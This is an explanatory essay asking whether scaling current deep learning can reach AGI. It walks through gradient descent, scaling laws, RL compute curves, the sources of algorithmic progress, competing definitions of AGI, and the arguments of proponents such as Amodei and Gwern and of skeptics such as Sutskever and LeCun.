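# Can scaling current deep learning reach artificial general intelligence, or are new learning algorithms needed?

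## What would it mean for scaling alone to be enough?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Most attempts to build it use deep learning, in which a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, learns from examples. Since about 2020 the main way to improve these networks has been scaling, which means using more computation, adjustable numbers or data within a given training method. The results include systems that write software and solve research-level mathematics. Those systems also need far more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

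Some researchers expect scaling to reach AGI. Others think that people learn in a different and better way than current models do, and that someone has to find a comparable method for machines first. The two camps often mean different things by "scaling" and "AGI", and some of the disagreement disappears once they define these terms.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplication and addition, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. A single number, the loss, measures how far off the outputs are. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss.

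A network with two parameters is enough to show one step. It multiplies its input by *a* = 1, then multiplies the result by *b* = 3. For an input of 2, it computes 2 × 1 = 2, then 2 × 3 = 6. The right answer is 10, so the output is 4 too low and the squared-error loss is 16.

To reduce the loss, the training program must calculate how the loss changes with each parameter. Backpropagation does this by working from the output back toward the input, using the chain rule of calculus. At an output of 6, the loss changes at a rate of −8 per unit of output (twice the error of −4). The output rises by 2 for each unit of *b*, so the slope for *b* is −8 × 2 = −16. Each unit of *a* adds 2 to the middle value, which *b* then triples, so the slope for *a* is −8 × 3 × 2 = −48. Both slopes are negative, so a small increase in either parameter lowers the loss, and increasing *a* lowers it about three times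 as much as the same increase in *b*.

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each slope. With a multiple of 0.01, *a* becomes 1.48 and *b* becomes 3.16. The same input now gives about 9.35, and the loss falls from 16 to about 0.42. The slopes are accurate only near the current values, so the steps must be small. A multiple of 0.05 would have raised the output to almost 26 and the loss to about 251.

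Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, because without one any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Training averages the slopes over many examples at a time. Otherwise the procedure is the same, and one backward pass computes the slopes for all the billions of parameters.

### From random parameters to a working model

Current language models go through two broad phases of training. The first, pretraining, consists mostly of predicting the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.

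The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the system on its own attempts. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, described the usual method to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a late 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem and produces thousands of steps of reasoning or action, ending in a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished a solution.

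Once the company releases the model, the parameters stop changing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) calls models in use "frozen". A frozen model can still adapt to examples or instructions in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change its parameters. A system with continual learning would acquire lasting new skills after training without losing old ones.

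### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A figure for it is meaningful only if we specify what the learner already knew and how well it has to perform.

Starting knowledge can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 candidates, and each example eliminates half of the remaining candidates. A learner that starts with all 1,024 needs ten examples to find the rule, while one that starts with only four candidates, including the correct one, needs two. Both use the same method of elimination, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the prior, meaning what a learner favors before it sees the data.

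The target error rate matters just as much. Suppose one learner reaches 10% error after 100 examples and 1% after 10,000, while another reaches 10% after 200 and 1% after 2,000. The first needs half as much data as the second to reach 10% error, but five times as much to reach 1%.

Sutskever's best-known illustration shows how easily a learner's starting point can be overlooked. One student practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever told Patel that today's models are like the first student, only more so. The hundredfold difference in practice would measure learning ability only if both students had the same starting point. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that such students have "it".

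The same ambiguity affects any comparison between models and people. In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with Patel, the Anthropic chief executive granted that pretraining uses trillions of tokens and that no human encounters trillions of words. He added that models start from random parameters, while evolution has already wired much of the human brain. A model needs an enormous amount of data if the count starts from random parameters, but once trained, it may learn a new task from a few examples in its input. An argument can count from either point, but it is wrong if it switches between them.

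### Two readings of "scaling alone"

In the narrow sense, "scaling alone" means making the present training recipe larger and changing nothing else. This fits Sutskever's description of pretraining, in which some computation and data go into a network of a certain size, and increasing all three reliably gives a better result. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from parameters, data or computation, made this a low-risk way for companies to spend money.

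The wide reading of "current deep learning" covers any neural network that learns by gradient descent, including ordinary improvements to data, objectives and architecture (the layout of the network). A method counts as a new learning algorithm only if it changes how a system learns from data in a way that goes beyond such improvements.

Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which dates from 2017, holds that clever new techniques matter little, but compute is not the only thing it says does matter. As Amodei recalled it to Patel, the list has seven items: raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two concerning numerical stability. The item about objectives is broad enough to include both predicting the next token and pursuing a goal for a reward.

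That makes RL on reasoning, which produced the first "reasoning models" in 2024, hard to classify. Amodei treats it as a continuation of earlier scaling, since scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount. Sutskever also speaks of a move from one type of scaling to another, but then says he "wouldn't even call it scaling". Khoja and Hiscott class the first reasoning models as a "standard breakthrough", which is larger than routine engineering but smaller than a paradigm shift such as the pretrained transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. On the definitions used here, RL on reasoning fell outside the narrow reading when it was new, but it has since become part of the standard recipe. It was always inside the wide reading, because gradient descent still did the learning and only the objective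 and the source of data had changed. The narrow reading therefore changes over time, and a forecast that "scaling is enough" covers different methods depending on its date.

A learned value function, a network that estimates partway through a task how well things are going, is harder to classify. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends, and a value function could similarly show that a line of reasoning is unpromising a thousand steps before any grader scores the answer. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but holds that training without them could reach the same results, "just more slowly". That places them inside the wide reading. But if training without them took a thousand times the data or computation, nobody would do it, and the gain in efficiency would in practice be a gain in ability.

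Sutskever draws a similar lesson about the vocabulary. If someone found a whole other way of training models, he told Patel, one could ask, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" He thought the line became "a little bit ambiguous". The clear cases lie at the two ends:

| Change | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the parameters, data and computation | Inside | Inside |
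| RL on reasoning | Outside in 2024, inside now | Inside |
| A learned value function | Outside, unless already in the recipe | Inside |
| An add-on module that gradient descent keeps updating during use | Outside | Arguable |
| A learning rule that replaces gradient descent | Outside | Outside |

Even an invention as large as the pretrained transformer fits the wide reading, because it still learns by gradient descent. Someone who expects scaling to suffice may therefore be predicting the same future as someone who expects two more inventions of that size. The wide claim is definite only when it comes with an estimate of how many breakthroughs remain and how large they are.

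### Definitions of AGI that change the answer

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This definition does not require sample efficiency, so a company could meet it by training a model for one occupation after another, even if doing so took enormous amounts of data.

By that kind of standard, Sutskever pointed out, a human being is not an AGI, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. His own target is something like a superintelligent 15-year-old who is very eager but not yet knowledgeable, and who goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever agreed when Patel restated this as the difference between a mind that knows how to do every job and one that can learn to. They were discussing superintelligence, but the distinction also applies to AGI, and it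 is an old one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2007 book that required AGI to learn to solve problems it "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness goes further in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would have read far less than they have. Today's pretraining fails that standard whatever the finished model can do, so accepting the standard rules out scaling alone.

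AGI here means a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, a standard that falls between OpenAI's and Bach's. This standard doesn't limit how much data the system can use during training. But learning a new job is itself a cognitive task, so the finished system has to learn one about as well as people do.

Two groups have tried to make definitions of this kind measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Reasoning on novel problems improved the most, from 0 to 7 points out of 10, while mathematics and hearing gained 6 each. Three scores did not change: speed, retrieval of stored knowledge (where both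 models lost points for making things up), and long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero.

The zero for long-term memory storage matters most to the choice between readings, because that is the framework's name for continual learning. Users work around the gap by putting everything relevant into a very long input, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider inefficient and unworkable for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters, which is the case marked arguable in the table above. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also does not state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

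These scores are now old. As late as August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the published table. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would score higher, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%.

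Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different standard. They list ten faculties, including learning, and would compare a system's scores with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People and machines would get the same instructions and number of examples. They would judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so a trained model that learns quickly would pass regardless of how much data it was trained on.

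The choice of definition mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is evidence that Astra can learn quickly after training, but it is little evidence that Astra can retain a skill for months, and no evidence that it meets Bach's demand for less reading.

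### Four positions

The simplest of the four positions is that scaling in the narrow sense is enough, meaning that today's recipe, including RL, needs only more computation, parameters and data to reach artificial general intelligence. It is also the easiest to refute, because it is false if even one change to the recipe is necessary.

A more common view is that scaling is enough only on the wide reading, in which gradient descent on neural networks will reach AGI but will need better objectives, data and architectures along the way. Amodei's seven items fit this view, and so does Khoja and Hiscott's forecast that AGI requires one standard breakthrough, in continual learning, and a lot of routine engineering. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% on the Hendrycks scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since said that newer models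 made him more confident.

Others hold that AGI needs a new learning algorithm. Sutskever comes close to this view. He believes that people's ability to learn suggests a machine-learning principle that current training lacks, though he has not said publicly what it is. People who hold this view can accept every scaling law and still expect that scaling current methods will not reach AGI.

It is also possible that a new algorithm is necessary but that scaled systems will find it themselves. This requires AI that can do AI research, which may be easier to build than AI that can do everything. Hendrycks and colleagues list such "recursive AI" separately from AGI and allow that it could come first. Todd gave about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029, and thought fully general AI could follow soon after.

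## Why do proponents expect scaling to be enough?

Proponents of scaling argue mostly from past results. They say that neural networks have improved predictably as companies trained them with more computation and data, and that training on a wide range of material has given these networks general skills. They also say that the remaining failures resemble earlier ones that went away with scale, and that the money, chips and data for further scaling will keep coming. If all four claims hold, scaling should be enough to reach AGI.

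### Where the argument comes from

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the historical argument for scaling. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, methods built on human understanding of the game lost out to the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress leveled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

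This history is evidence for methods that can use more computation, but it doesn't show that gradient descent on text is the right one to scale. Sutton wanted systems that can discover as people do, and warned against ones that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing contains many of those discoveries. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as far from convinced by language models.

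Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis is more specific about what to scale, and lists seven factors. A company can increase three of them (raw computation, data quantity and training time) just by spending more. The other four take design work: the quality and breadth of the data, the objective, normalization, and conditioning (the last two keep training numerically stable). The hypothesis therefore belongs to the wide reading of "scaling alone".

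Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted smooth curves to the loss of language models as computation, data and parameters grew. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, applied one such curve to GPT-3, the OpenAI model of that year:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

*C* is training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase reliably cuts the loss by about 10%, so halving the loss would take almost two million times as much computation.

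Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also explained why a lower loss might lead to intelligence. A program that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences it generates start to make sense. People predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong about logic, causes and other minds. Those errors barely affect the average. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses at random.

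That example suggests that a small drop in loss may hide a large gain in ability, which supports the case for scaling, but it also means that training only weakly rewards fixing the errors that matter most. Gwern listed the possible consequences: the necessary text might not exist, or the architecture might level off at poor performance. Gwern concluded that neither was happening because GPT-3 had learned new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to.

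### Is the improvement predictable?

Scaling is enough to lower pretraining loss. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between a fictional believer and skeptic. The believer points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computation.

However, forecasting a model's loss doesn't tell us what the model will be able to do. When asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do, Gwern answered, "I don't know." Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the power law for error rates is falsifiable, but the claim that new abilities emerge as errors fall is not, because nobody predicts which abilities will appear or when. An argument about AGI depends on that second claim.

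Reinforcement learning (RL) scores measure abilities more directly, because they are usually the share of problems solved. Amodei bases his claim that RL scales as pretraining did on log-linear gains, in which each tenfold increase in training raises the score by about the same amount. He told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic saw this pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks" besides the mathematics contests, but he gave no figures.

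Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found a different shape. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on RL, mainly on mathematics problems. Scores rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off, following this formula:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000. So RL performance can improve predictably, as Amodei holds, and still level off.

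The two shapes are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, gets half of its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours, and has *B* = 1:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Log-linear forecast from the first three rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
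| 160,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Anyone who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours could honestly report log-linear scaling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. When they fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs, the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run that also included coding problems leveled off. Meta has also reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model, but no score can exceed 100%, so the log-linear pattern must eventually end on any single test.

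A ceiling for one RL recipe doesn't apply to RL in general. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by using a larger model, longer reasoning, and larger batches of problems, all of which fit the narrow reading of scaling. They also raised it by changing the loss function, and more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer took it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe. These are ordinary improvements, but only the wide reading counts them as scaling. Their main measurements used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves mostly show improvement on the kind of problem the model was trained on.

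### Does broad training give general skills?

Amodei argues that models generalize better when they learn from broader data, and he cites two early OpenAI models as evidence. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 generalized better after learning from a much broader sample, web pages linked on Reddit. Amodei recalled giving such a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. Gwern cites a similar result from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels did worse on other levels, but agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

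Amodei expects RL to repeat this as training moves from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. The public experiments cover only narrow training. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help consistently on other tasks. These mixed results are what we would expect from narrow training if Amodei's comparison with GPT-1 is right, so they are only weak evidence against his view. They do show that better mathematics scores alone are not evidence of better general reasoning.

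The same experiments provide evidence on whether RL teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues let each model attempt a problem up to 1,024 times. On several mathematics tests, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Even this gain may not reflect a new skill, because RL could have made the model use a strategy more often that it already had but rarely used.

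A harder objection comes from how companies train their models. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year by hiring experts to produce examples and grading guides for individual skills, including ones as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. If broad training produced general skills easily, companies should not need to buy training data for so many separate ones. Amodei replies that the purpose of this training is generalization, as it was with web text, and that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill. The cost of adding another skill should fall as training broadens if Amodei is right, but stay roughly the same if Patel is.

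### Do failures go away with scale?

Newer models have fixed several well-known failures of language models. According to Patel's 2023 essay, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed common-sense failures in ChatGPT that GPT-4 fixed about a month later. The skeptic in the essay raised newer objections. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%, which the skeptic took to show that language models are terrible at long tasks. The skeptic also said that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities.

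Results over the past three years have gone against skeptics of scaling. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

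AI has also solved famous open problems. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, built on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier with no human input. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

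I would not credit all of this to scale in the narrow sense. In the 2023 essay, the skeptic extrapolated the pretraining curves and found that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about 70-fold in three years, which is far too little to close that gap. Yet AI produced publishable theorems by 2026. The skeptic assumed that larger pretraining was the only way forward, but companies found another way by adding RL on reasoning.

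The successes are also concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to check. Amodei told Patel that his remaining doubt was about tasks without such checks, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel, although he already saw skills carrying over to them. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent still falls short of a professional on almost three fifths of the projects. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, the same as GPT-4. The disappearance of past failures is a good reason to doubt claims that the next one is permanent, but we can't tell from it which of today's failures more scale will fix.

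### Will resources keep growing?

Proponents expect scaling to keep working because it has worked so far, and revenue has grown with it. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 essay "Will Scaling Work?", written as a debate, the believer in scaling calculates that companies could scale GPT-4 up another 10,000 times before the cost reached 1% of world economic output.

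Growth at this pace matters because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the inputs. If each tenfold increase in computation produces one more step of progress, growth of 4.1-fold a year produces a step about every 20 months. At 1.5-fold a year, the same step would take almost six years.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip production reaches its limits. It roughly estimated that AI chips were using about 15% of chip factory capacity at the time. Fewer than three doublings would use up the rest, after which growth would depend on how fast companies can build new factories.

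Data may also run short, because the supply of human-written web text is finite and better filtering can yield only limited gains. RL eases the shortage where a program can check the answers, since the model then produces its own training examples. Training data for real jobs is harder to get, because someone may have to collect examples of each job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that this collection could take decades and concludes that it would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. The premise looks safe for the next few years and uncertain after about 2029.

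### What caused the progress?

Deep learning has improved so far because companies used more computation, researchers found better algorithms, and both improved the data. Researchers compare these causes by converting each improvement into an equivalent increase in computation. For example, if a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the computation, it counts as a tenfold gain.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to estimate that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Raw computation grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. Computation therefore contributed about seven powers of ten to the total gain, and better methods contributed a little over four.

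Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took small models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements overlapped, so their combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

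Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from two changes that help more at larger scale. The first is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of 8-fold to 29-fold from this switch in small models and, extending the trend to 2023 budgets, estimated a gain of about 350-fold. The second is Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between parameters and data. The researchers estimated its gain at 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain the researchers could explain.

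Growth in compute can itself raise the measured efficiency of algorithms. Byrnes (2026) gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose researchers switch to the transformer in 2018, and its advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 compute budgets than at 2018 budgets. Even if nobody invents anything after the switch, measured algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold by 2025. That gain still depends on the earlier invention of the transformer.

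The 350-fold figure is uncertain, partly because the models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters. A critic quoted in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Another commenter counted more than 40 innovations in recent models that the experiments left out. One of the researchers replied that they were trying to explain progress only up to 2023, and that several of the missing innovations came later.

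None of this measures the effect of better data, which may be the largest efficiency gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. These gains overlap too, so the newest data and recipe together cut computation about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

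Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect. Large models may also depend less on filtered text, because they have enough capacity to learn both the good text and the bad.

| Source | Period | What was compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Computation needed for a given loss | About 3,400-fold less, mostly from two changes that gain with scale |
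| Byrnes | 2019–2026 | Cost of matching GPT-2 | 600-fold less: perhaps 6 from hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from data |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Computation needed for a given benchmark score | 12-fold less from data, 3.7-fold less from recipes |

Byrnes's split is a guess, offered as a plausibility check, and he says he has no experience training language models. He puts the gain from core learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer, at probably less than tenfold. Amodei's 2025 estimate is much higher, at about fourfold a year, but Byrnes suspects that it double-counts some growth in hardware and computation.

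The three causes are difficult to separate, even in principle, for the years since 2024. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes RL as a way of turning computation into data, because the model trains on its own successful attempts. But a commenter on Byrnes's post replied that this data would be useless without the algorithm. Millidge (2025) adds in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that RL began to work partly because pretraining had made models good enough to succeed occasionally. He attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up models and data, and thinks algorithms started to contribute more after that.

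Patel's other argument for data is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy its training tricks that way. This is suggestive, but competitors can also learn tricks from published papers, and DeepSeek and other open-model developers publish many of their own.

### Which reading of "scaling alone" does the record support?

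Past progress is evidence against the narrow claim that the current recipe needs only more scale. Someone who made that claim about GPT-3's recipe in 2020 would have missed the Chinchilla correction, years of work on data, and RL on reasoning. Even in 2023, the same claim about GPT-4's recipe would have missed RL on reasoning, which the results of 2025 and 2026 depended on. Today's recipe could be the first that needs no further change, but nothing in this history makes that likely.

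The wide reading fits much better. The learning algorithm was gradient descent on neural networks throughout, and every major change was to the architecture, the data or the objective. There were few such changes, and the largest ones worked because computation kept growing. This is roughly what we would expect from Amodei's seven factors.

It is less clear how far the trend will continue. If Patel is right that models improved mainly because companies widened and improved their data, then past progress is good evidence that gradient descent can train models to do almost any task well, given enough examples or a reliable checker. It is much weaker evidence that models are getting better at learning from little data, which they will need to do to learn a new job about as well as a person does.

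## What do skeptics say is missing?

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it wasn't (Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). By early 2025, LeCun had told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" large language models (Fortune, 2025).

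The two now share a conclusion but still disagree about what is missing. The same is true of most prominent skeptics, and some of their explanations contradict each other.

### Sutskever: people have a better way of learning

Ilya Sutskever's argument, as he gave it to Patel in November 2025, has four steps:

1. Models generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope worse with anything that differs from their training.
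2. Evolution could explain part of this. Our ancestors needed vision, hearing and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with a very good prior for them.
3. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.
4. So people probably don't rely on a complicated prior. They have a better general method of learning.

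For the first step, Sutskever pointed to models that passed hard tests but failed at easy work. A coding model would fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He suspected that companies, wanting good scores at release, choose RL tasks that resemble the tests. A model trained this way would resemble the student with 10,000 hours of practice, and Sutskever and Patel agreed that the 100-hour student would have the better career. The bug example is weaker now that models complete some software tasks that take skilled people a full day, but models still need more practice than people do.

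The third step is the weakest, because a recent skill can reuse old abilities. Algebra draws on the abilities to track objects, compare quantities and use language, and evolution may have prepared people for all three. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this reuse "neuronal recycling". When people learn to read, for example, reading takes over a part of the brain that already recognized shapes. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn.

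Video games are a recent invention, but an experiment suggests that people can rely heavily on older knowledge to play them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a simple game to remove the cues that players normally rely on, such as objects that look like what they are. In the most heavily altered version, the time people needed to finish rose from about 2 minutes to over 20. The experiment doesn't separate what players were born with from what they learned in childhood, but either way, much of their speed in the original game came from knowledge they already had.

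Sutskever's own account of driving has the same problem. He thinks teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours because they have a robust internal sense of how well they are doing, which he compares to a value function. He also suspects that evolution built emotions into this sense. He cites a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and took hours to choose socks, though he was still articulate and could solve puzzles. If Sutskever is right, a prior that evolved long ago helps people learn a skill that is little more than a century old.

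He could reply that a simple prior that helps with everything is nearly the same as a better learning method. The difference matters here, though, because a network might acquire a prior through pretraining, which would leave the wide reading of scaling intact, while the need for a different learning method would contradict it. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining "may or may not" be able to supply what emotions do for people. He also said that neurons might do more computation than we think, in which case part of the human advantage would be computing power.

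If a standard model learned unfamiliar skills from as little practice as people need, and kept them, it would prove Sutskever wrong. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against him on how much practice a model needs, but not on whether it keeps the skills.

Sutskever also claimed that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. On the curve that Gwern applied to GPT-3, 100 times the computation lowers the loss by about 20%. At the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, a 100-fold increase would take a little over three years, so the claim could be tested around the start of 2029. Companies will have changed their training methods by then, so it will be hard to say how much of the result came from scale.

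### LeCun: models can't predict the physical world

LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, thinks the missing piece is a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of actions. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he argued that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His reason, given in Seoul that October and reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), was that coding and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is far less predictable.

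A language model chooses its next token from a list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give each one a probability. No model could do the same for every possible image, because even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. This is an obstacle to applying the language-model method directly to images, but not to using gradient descent. Video generators trained by gradient descent already produce plausible frames without listing the alternatives.

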